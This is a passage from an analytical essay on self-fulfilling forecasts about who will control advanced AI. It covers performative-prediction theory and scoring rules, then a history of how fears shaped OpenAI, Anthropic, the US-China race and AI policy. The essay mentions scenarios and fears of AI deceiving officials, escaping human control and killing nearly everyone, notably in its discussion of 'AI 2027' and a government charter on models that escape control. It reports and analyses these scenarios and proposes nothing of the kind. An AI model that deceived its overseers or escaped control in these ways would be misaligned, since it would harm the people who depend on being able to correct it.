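*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to machine learning. The paper defines a "performative" prediction as one that influences what it predicts. Its example is a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A prediction is performatively stable if, once it is published, no other prediction would have a lower expected error on the resulting data. A forecaster who publishes a stable prediction and collects the results therefore has no reason to change it. For a single probability scored by squared error, stability means that p = f(p).

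Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating converges to a unique stable prediction if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the prediction changes by one unit. In the formula that penalises errors, γ is the minimum curvature and β limits how fast the slope can change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1.

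Both examples in the table meet this condition. Starting from 45%, the self-fulfilling forecast moves to 37%, 32% and 29%, while the self-defeating one moves to 13%, 32% and 21%. Each update removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%. With a stronger reaction, such as f(p) = 0.55 − 1.2p with a minimum of zero, the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0% and 55%. A high forecast then prompts so much action that the next one is low, which leads to so much neglect that the following one is high again.

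*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, past the threshold, finding a stable prediction can be as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which there is probably no efficient method. This result concerns models with many parameters. A forecaster with one continuous f who could try different forecasts and see the true probability each time would quickly find a consistent one.

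Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among past predictions. Suppose people always prevent an outcome if the published forecast is 50% or more, and otherwise let it happen. No single forecast is stable, because the outcome's probability drops from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 50%. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the outcome will happen half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done much better on the same events. They prove that such a random mix exists however people react, and that many common learning methods find one.

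These methods learn from many repetitions, such as thousands of loans. We will find out only once who controls advanced AI, so forecasters can't use these methods to decide what number to publish. But the theory shows that the strength of people's reaction to a forecast matters as much as its direction.

An accurate forecast may still be a bad one to publish. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, but that such predictions may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data that a stable prediction produces never contradict it.

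They also distinguish between reducing errors by learning how the world works and reducing them by steering the world towards the forecast. OpenAI's forecast about automating its own research, for example, is also a plan, so the company can make the forecast more accurate by carrying out the plan.

### Four routes from forecasts to power

Beliefs about AI can affect who holds power in at least four ways. The table marks each with a plus if the belief probably makes an outcome more likely, and a minus if it probably makes it less likely.

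| Belief | Response | Effect on the outcome people expect | Effect on a concentrated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will dominate AI | Race the rival | Unclear for that rival, + for dominance by someone | + |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | Restrict strong models | − if the restrictions work | + |
| A few companies will hold the power | Audits, competition law, wider access | − | − |
| Decisions about AI will stay democratic | Invest in courts, regulators and public oversight | + | − |
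| Decisions about AI will stay democratic | Complacency | − | + |

Fear of a rival resembles Merton's example of two nations that arm against each other. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains on the other, but both reach an intelligence explosion sooner, when a small lead could become decisive. Racing could instead reduce the concentration of power if it keeps several developers level. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of essays on AI and war, describes stories about AI innovation as tools of geopolitical competition and describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in defence. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus claims that people who warned about imminent, world-changing AI gave its developers free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. That is plausible, but Marcus doesn't measure how much of the companies'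 growth came from the warnings.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can lead to restrictions that prevent the catastrophe but leave the strongest models with fewer organisations, fulfilling a forecast of concentrated power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that forecasts of catastrophe already shape policy. They cite a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction, and a California bill on catastrophic risks. The governor rejected the bill, so these examples are better evidence that forecasts reach politicians than that they change outcomes. Bareis and colleagues also describe critics who think talk of uncontrollable AI draws attention away from the power of large technology companies, which would also help concentrate power.

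Fear of concentration should reduce concentration if it leads to checks that work. It could increase it if governments respond by handing the companies' powers to a president, or if each company decides that it must win the race to stop somebody worse from winning.

Confidence that decisions will stay democratic can make that outcome more or less likely, depending on how people respond. Some people join a campaign or support a regulator because others are doing so and it seems likely to succeed. Other people contribute only when the cause seems to be in danger. Confidence that AI will be widely used or that income will be shared could work the same way, but success with either might make people complacent about keeping decisions democratic.

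A forecast can affect the outcome in several ways at once, and these effects can mask one another. Suppose a published forecast p of concentration causes racing, which adds 0.6p to the true probability, and also causes checks, which subtract 0.4p. If the probability would otherwise be 20%, then the true probability is f(p) = 0.20 + 0.2p, and the consistent forecast is again 25%. Publishing 45% raises the true probability to only 29%. An observer might conclude that the forecast hardly mattered, even though it caused a lot of racing and regulation.

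### A simulation of the public's reaction

The forum post that puts the chance of stable autocracy above 50% relies partly on a simulation of whether the public would react in time. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with AI. That is a reason for caution, but the simulation is still worth examining because its assumptions are fairly explicit.

In the simulation, AI companies' share of power grows with their capability lead, the value of the labour they displace and their share of the market. Public awareness rises with visible unemployment after a delay of 1.5 years. New policy follows awareness after another 2.5 years. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying as their power grows, which weakens the laws. The force that remains is

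policy strength × (1 − capture),

where capture is the fraction of a law's effect that lobbying removes. If policy strength is 80% and capture is 90%, for example, only 8% remains.

In the main version, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The companies reach 60% of power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers. In every case, less than 8% of the possible reaction remains by then.

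Some inputs are measured, such as the growing length of tasks that AI agents can complete and a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying between 2023 and 2024. But the conversion from task length to a share of power is a guess, as is the assumption that lobbying will keep growing exponentially from a small base. The 1.5-year delay in awareness, the effectiveness of laws and the maximum level of capture are also largely guesses, and the post calls the 60% threshold a modelling choice. The 2.5-year policy delay is shorter than the delays in both historical examples the post cites, which were four years for the EU's data protection law and six for the first American antitrust act.

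The result depends heavily on capture, which the post describes as the least well-grounded part. If capture were 50% in the example above, 40% of the possible reaction would remain, five times as much as in that example. The post also says its dates could be wrong by three to five years, which could move the last chance to intervene from 2027 to as late as 2032.

A more basic problem is that people in the simulation respond only to unemployment that has already happened, not to forecasts. In the notation above, f is flat, so no warning can change the result. Yet the post was itself a warning, and it calls for public stakes in AI infrastructure and limits on lobbying before it is too late. If people can act on such advice before they lose their jobs, the simulation leaves out the reaction the post was meant to cause.

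### How to judge a forecaster

People usually judge forecasters by whether their predictions came true, which can reward the wrong forecaster. If the self-defeating example in the first table is correct, a forecaster who publishes 45% leads people to act, which lowers the chance of a concentrated outcome to 13%. There is then an 87% chance that power will not become concentrated and the forecaster will look like an alarmist. A forecaster who publishes 0% leaves the risk at 40% but has a 60% chance of looking right.

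More careful scoring doesn't fully solve this. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

When forecasts can't affect events, an honest forecast gets the lowest penalty. In the self-defeating example, a forecast of about 32% gets the lowest penalty, even though the true chance would then be about 21%. In the self-fulfilling example, a forecast of 0% does, even though the true chance would then be 10%. A forecaster who cares only about minimizing the penalty would therefore exaggerate a danger that people will act to prevent, and deny one that becomes more likely when people believe in it.

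Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in the ordinary case can fail like this. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the highest-scoring forecast very close to a consistent one, provided that the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They also find that prediction markets tend to produce nearly consistent forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers auditing experts and penalising those who fail the audit, and proposes a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation.

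The public cannot use any of these rules to tell whether a particular warning prevented a disaster or was simply wrong. Anyone whose forecast fails can claim that people heeded it. To support that claim, the forecaster would have to show that somebody acted because of the warning and that the action was strong enough to change the outcome.

Comparisons can help show whether a forecast caused its own outcome. Merton discussed white trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes. Black strikebreakers almost disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them, which was good evidence that the exclusion had caused the behaviour. For AI, researchers could compare countries or industries that responded differently to the same warning, but they could not compare whole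 worlds in which advanced AI had different owners.

Forecasts are easier to judge when forecasters say what they expect both if nobody acts and if particular people do. For example, someone might predict that the five largest owners will hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028 unless competition authorities intervene. If the authorities do nothing and the share stays below half, the prediction was wrong. But a share below half would be almost no evidence about whether the prediction was right if the authorities had broken up the largest owners.

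## How fears about who will control AI have shaped the AI companies

OpenAI began partly because its founders feared that Google would control advanced AI. Some of its researchers later founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a more careful company at the frontier. Both companies now warn about concentrated power and hold a good deal of it. Their fears may have contributed to that concentration, but companies also raise money and build better products because it is profitable, so both might have done the same without the fear.

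One way to judge whether a founder is motivated by fear of a rival's power or only by profit is to compare how likely an action would be under each motive. To use invented numbers, if both kinds of founder would raise a billion dollars 90% of the time, raising it doesn't help tell them apart. If the fearful founder would turn away a very rich backer 40% of the time and the profit-seeker only 10%, a refusal multiplies the odds in favour of fear by four. This is why actions that sacrifice profit are better evidence of motive than profitable ones. Private messages written at the time are also better evidence than later statements to reporters or a court.

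### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up staff (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

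Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk was more worried about it than Altman was. "If they win, it will be really bad news," he wrote in 2016, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. This fear led him to urge OpenAI, in the same email, to offer researchers more money.

The founders also planned some limits on themselves. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

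A commercial motive doesn't explain the nonprofit very well, since the founders gave up the chance to own a valuable company. But the nonprofit also helped OpenAI recruit, because an idealistic structure was one of the few things it could offer that Google couldn't outbid. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to the other founders that they could stop sharing their science as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

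The emails are good evidence that fear of Google shaped when OpenAI began and what form it took. They're weaker evidence that OpenAI wouldn't exist without that fear, because Altman invested in start-ups for a living and AI was an obvious field to enter. The forecast that Google would dominate has so far been wrong, and OpenAI is a large part of the reason. The two companies used similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. Fear of Google's dominance has therefore helped to prevent it so far, but it also helped to start the race that both companies are now in.

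### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they needed far more money than donations would bring in, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive.

In September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. The forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the correspondence. Tom's Hardware attributes the phrase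 about Hassabis to Musk in 2016, but Sutskever wrote it to summarize Musk's fear.

This email is the best evidence in OpenAI's history that a belief about concentrated power changed what people did. It was private, it cited fear of concentrated power as a reason, and it angered Musk, the project's richest backer. He replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and he left the board in early 2018. Sutskever and Brockman had a selfish reason to object, since each would have had more influence in a company that Musk didn't control. But Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives in the same email, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

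The later fundraising is much harder to attribute to fear, because any plan to sell the best models would have required the same kind of money as keeping up with Google. Musk had said from the start that a $100 million target would look "hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending, and he wanted to announce $1 billion. But as a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote later, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested in it that year.

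Willison quotes an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, later an exhibit at the trial between Musk and OpenAI, in which Altman argued that releasing a model would discourage rivals and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Releasing a model can therefore be a way to keep the means of building AI in fewer hands, even as it spreads the use of AI. The email reads like ordinary competitive strategy, whereas one from seven years earlier was about keeping AI from one dominant company.

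In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. According to Fortune (2026), he sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. On May 18, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

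According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the jury decided a question of timing, not whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. The trial produced useful documents but no ruling on anyone's motives.

### Anthropic's reason for building at the frontier

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to start Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Anthropic's stated reasoning resembles Altman's in 2015. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds a research reason: some dangers appear only in the largest models, so studying them requires access to such models.

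Anthropic acted on these views at some commercial cost. It had a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used Claude for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. A company that only wanted profit would probably have launched first. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made holding back seem pointless.

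A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's pitch to investors included a prediction that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. This forecast of concentration gave investors a reason to fund Anthropic. If investors believed it, it became more likely to come true, because their money would go to the few companies already near the front. Anthropic may also have sincerely believed it, since the prospect that would attract investors would also worry safety researchers.

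*'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from a remark Amodei made about this bind in the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to keep such promises while its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic's founders had wanted a careful company at the frontier, but the need to stay there became a reason to be less careful.

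Anthropic may also have pushed its rivals toward caution. In September 2023 it published rules that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This sequence is only moderate evidence that they copied Anthropic, as it had hoped rivals would, because governments were pressing all three companies for such policies around the time of the first international AI safety summit.

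Anthropic's political record is also mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praises the company for sacrificing a lot to take bold stands, but criticises a leaked draft of an AI bill that the company had written. The draft would have overridden so many state laws that he did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill.

The founders' decision to leave OpenAI is decent evidence that their fear was sincere, because they could have become rich by staying there or joining Google. Their decision to keep building at the frontier in 2026 is hardly evidence of that, since the company has annualised revenue of $81 billion.

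### The race between the United States and China

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned about this kind of reasoning between countries in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that developers in a race could neglect safety, and that the winner could gain too much power. They also thought that talk of a race was dangerous even if no race existed, because it makes people treat careful discussion as delay and foreign researchers as enemies, and could persuade other countries to start racing.

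The Manhattan Project, which Altman invoked, is an uncomfortable precedent. It began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this. Almost everyone else stayed, because by then the work had other justifications and an enormous organisation behind it.

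Later researchers questioned how politicians described the AI race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but thought rivalry could tempt militaries to use systems before testing them properly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that American claims that it was racing could provoke it to start.

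AI companies helped spread the idea that AI is a contest with authoritarian states. Ma reports that Altman's 2024 op-ed called control of AI the "urgent question of our time". According to Stan, Altman was still describing AI as such a contest in July 2026, when Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports. As with their other proposals, the policy each company favored suited its business.

It's harder to show that this rhetoric changed what governments did. The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, mainly because it feared their military use. It already saw China as a rival without prompting from AI executives. The rhetoric probably mattered more afterwards, when it gave the companies an argument against rules that might slow them down. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

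Whatever was true in 2018, competition between American and Chinese companies is real now, as the alarm over Kimi K3 showed. Chinese companies had good commercial reasons to build language models once ChatGPT showed how many people wanted them, so the competition doesn't prove that the early warnings about race rhetoric were right. Talk of a race has probably made cooperation harder, but the evidence that it created the competition is weak. The competition also doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, the belief that would most tempt Washington to race.

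### Did "AI 2027" feed the race?

Critics made a more specific version of this charge against *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's best model. American officials then hesitate to slow down, despite evidence that their own AI is deceiving them, because China is only months behind. A reader could take this as a warning against racing or as a reason to race harder. Marcus's complaint about free publicity for AI developers also applies to such scenarios.

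Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance wondered what would happen if China didn't pause too, and whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The scenario doesn't seem to have changed his mind in either direction, although his answer looks like the reaction the critics feared. He had already told a summit in Paris in February, two months before the scenario appeared, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

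The scenario's creators reply that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them. They wrote two endings and said they endorsed neither. In the ending where the race continues, the AI systems kill nearly everyone, so no one gains by winning. The group has since proposed a plan based on a verified agreement between the United States and China.

This answers the criticism about intentions better than the criticism about effects. Readers may remember the theft and China's small lag but forget the ending, and forecasters can't control which part politicians repeat. Still, it is plausible but unproven that *AI 2027* is a self-fulfilling forecast. Nobody has identified a decision that a government or company would have made differently without it, and the companies were already spending heavily and talking about superintelligence before it came out.

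### Altman's "ring of power"

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home. In a post later that day, Altman wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI were justified. He also wrote that the prospect of controlling AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things", including people who run AI companies. In J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, the ring gives its owner great power and corrupts even people who want to use it for good.

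PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes Altman clarifying that the ring is the all-consuming philosophy of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself. His solution was to share the technology. He also wanted AI to be governed democratically, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, which notes that he was responding to both the attack and a critical New Yorker investigation of his leadership.

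The comparison to the ring fits the record so far. Altman and Musk wanted an alternative to Google, Sutskever and Brockman didn't trust Musk with control, and Amodei's group left to build an alternative to OpenAI. Each group thought someone else would be a dangerous owner of the technology, and each ended up trying to build it. But the post is a retrospective account by someone who benefits from making a competitive industry look like a moral trap, and it can't establish that these fears caused the competition.

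### Trading liberty for safety

Altman took the argument further in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said he feared both that AI could escape human control and that a few people could end up controlling it, and that fear of the first might bring about the second. He said some people are so frightened by the risks that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." He wanted society to steer AI through its choices instead.

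Wheatley thinks this was almost certainly aimed at Amodei, though Altman named nobody. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, had published a similar argument in July on the blog Windows on Theory. He warned that fear of AI can lead people to believe that the "good guys must win" and that the end justifies the means. He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a well-behaved AI is no substitute for democracy.

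Amodei hasn't answered Altman's remarks directly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reports that, a week before those remarks, he wrote a long post on X defending his support for regulation and his warnings about risk, and rejecting the idea that regulation must concentrate power. In November, he told Axios that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times reports that he also warned that AI may need limits on its ability to improve itself.

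Both men reject the trade in principle, but they disagree about which policies amount to it. Amodei would let a government block the release of a dangerous model, and someone who distrusts that government could fairly call this a loss of liberty. Amodei could reply that an airline doesn't lose its liberty when it has to prove its aircraft are safe, and that his proposals would restrict the companies' power as well as their customers'.

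Two events in 2026 give some support to Altman's causal claim. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it feared misuse, and a government order then limited access to the model's successors. But both restrictions were partly temporary, so they show that fear can concentrate access for a while, not that it leads to lasting control by a few people.

Altman has also supported restrictions himself. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he named loss of control and concentrated power as the two main dangers and welcomed a federal safety framework. The same month, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as wanting outside help to slow down. By October he was arguing that the world should accept some scams, hacks and other misuse because AI's benefits are much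 larger. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presents this as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development. These views are compatible if one is strict about catastrophes and tolerant of smaller harms, which is roughly what Altman has said since February.

Altman's statements about competition are harder to reconcile. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). He also said that a company's commitment to safety shouldn't depend on what its rivals do (Constantin's *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (2026)). Yet at the October staff meeting where he described three endgames for AI, he reportedly said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势*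 (2026) notes the contradiction and adds that Altman had complained to staff that there were few workable proposals for slowing down.

OpenAI did pause training that year, but it could pause a particular model for safety and still refuse to give up its overall position. The account of the meeting is second-hand. If it's accurate, Altman was showing the ring's effect on his own company, since he thinks one company's control of AI would be terrible and concludes that his company must stay near the front. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute would also try to keep up for the sake of profit, even if its chief executive had never worried about who controls AI.

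### Rules against helping a power grab

Some warnings have led companies to write restrictions on the use of their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, includes an absolute ban on helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains that people who grabbed power in the past needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to take part, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

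This rule turns the argument about loyal AI workforces from the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups into an instruction. The timing and the shared reasoning suggest that such warnings influenced the rule, though they don't show which warning did. Commercial motives explain it poorly, because hardly any customer would choose a chatbot for its refusal to help with a coup. But Anthropic loses very little ordinary business by adopting the rule, so adopting it isn't strong evidence of conviction. Anthropic lost government business by refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which is much stronger evidence.

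OpenAI's rules are less specific about coups. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI updated the document in late October 2026, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

In both cases the company writes the rule, trains the model to follow it and can change it later. Outsiders can read the documents but can't easily tell whether an internal model follows the same rules. The documents are good evidence that fear of concentrated power changed what the companies say they want, but weak evidence that the companies are harder to misuse.

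Checks that involve outsiders are still mostly plans. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want to launch a standards body around the end of the year but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research by January 15, 2027. The government's Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter in October that concentrates on reporting hacks, breaches and models that escape control, according to The News International. The charter followed incidents during testing, and officials seem to have responded more to those incidents than to a decade of forecasts.

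### The November 2026 elections

Voters are another possible check. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, and AI was a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Most of these fears about AI companies were not about a few people controlling the future.

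*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, concluded that AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes in the midterm elections outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. The national swing may have helped some of the winners. Anthropic had given $20 million to one pro-safety group in February, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

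According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. The new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, could address the complaints that candidates heard most often, about electricity prices and children's safety, without changing who controls frontier models.
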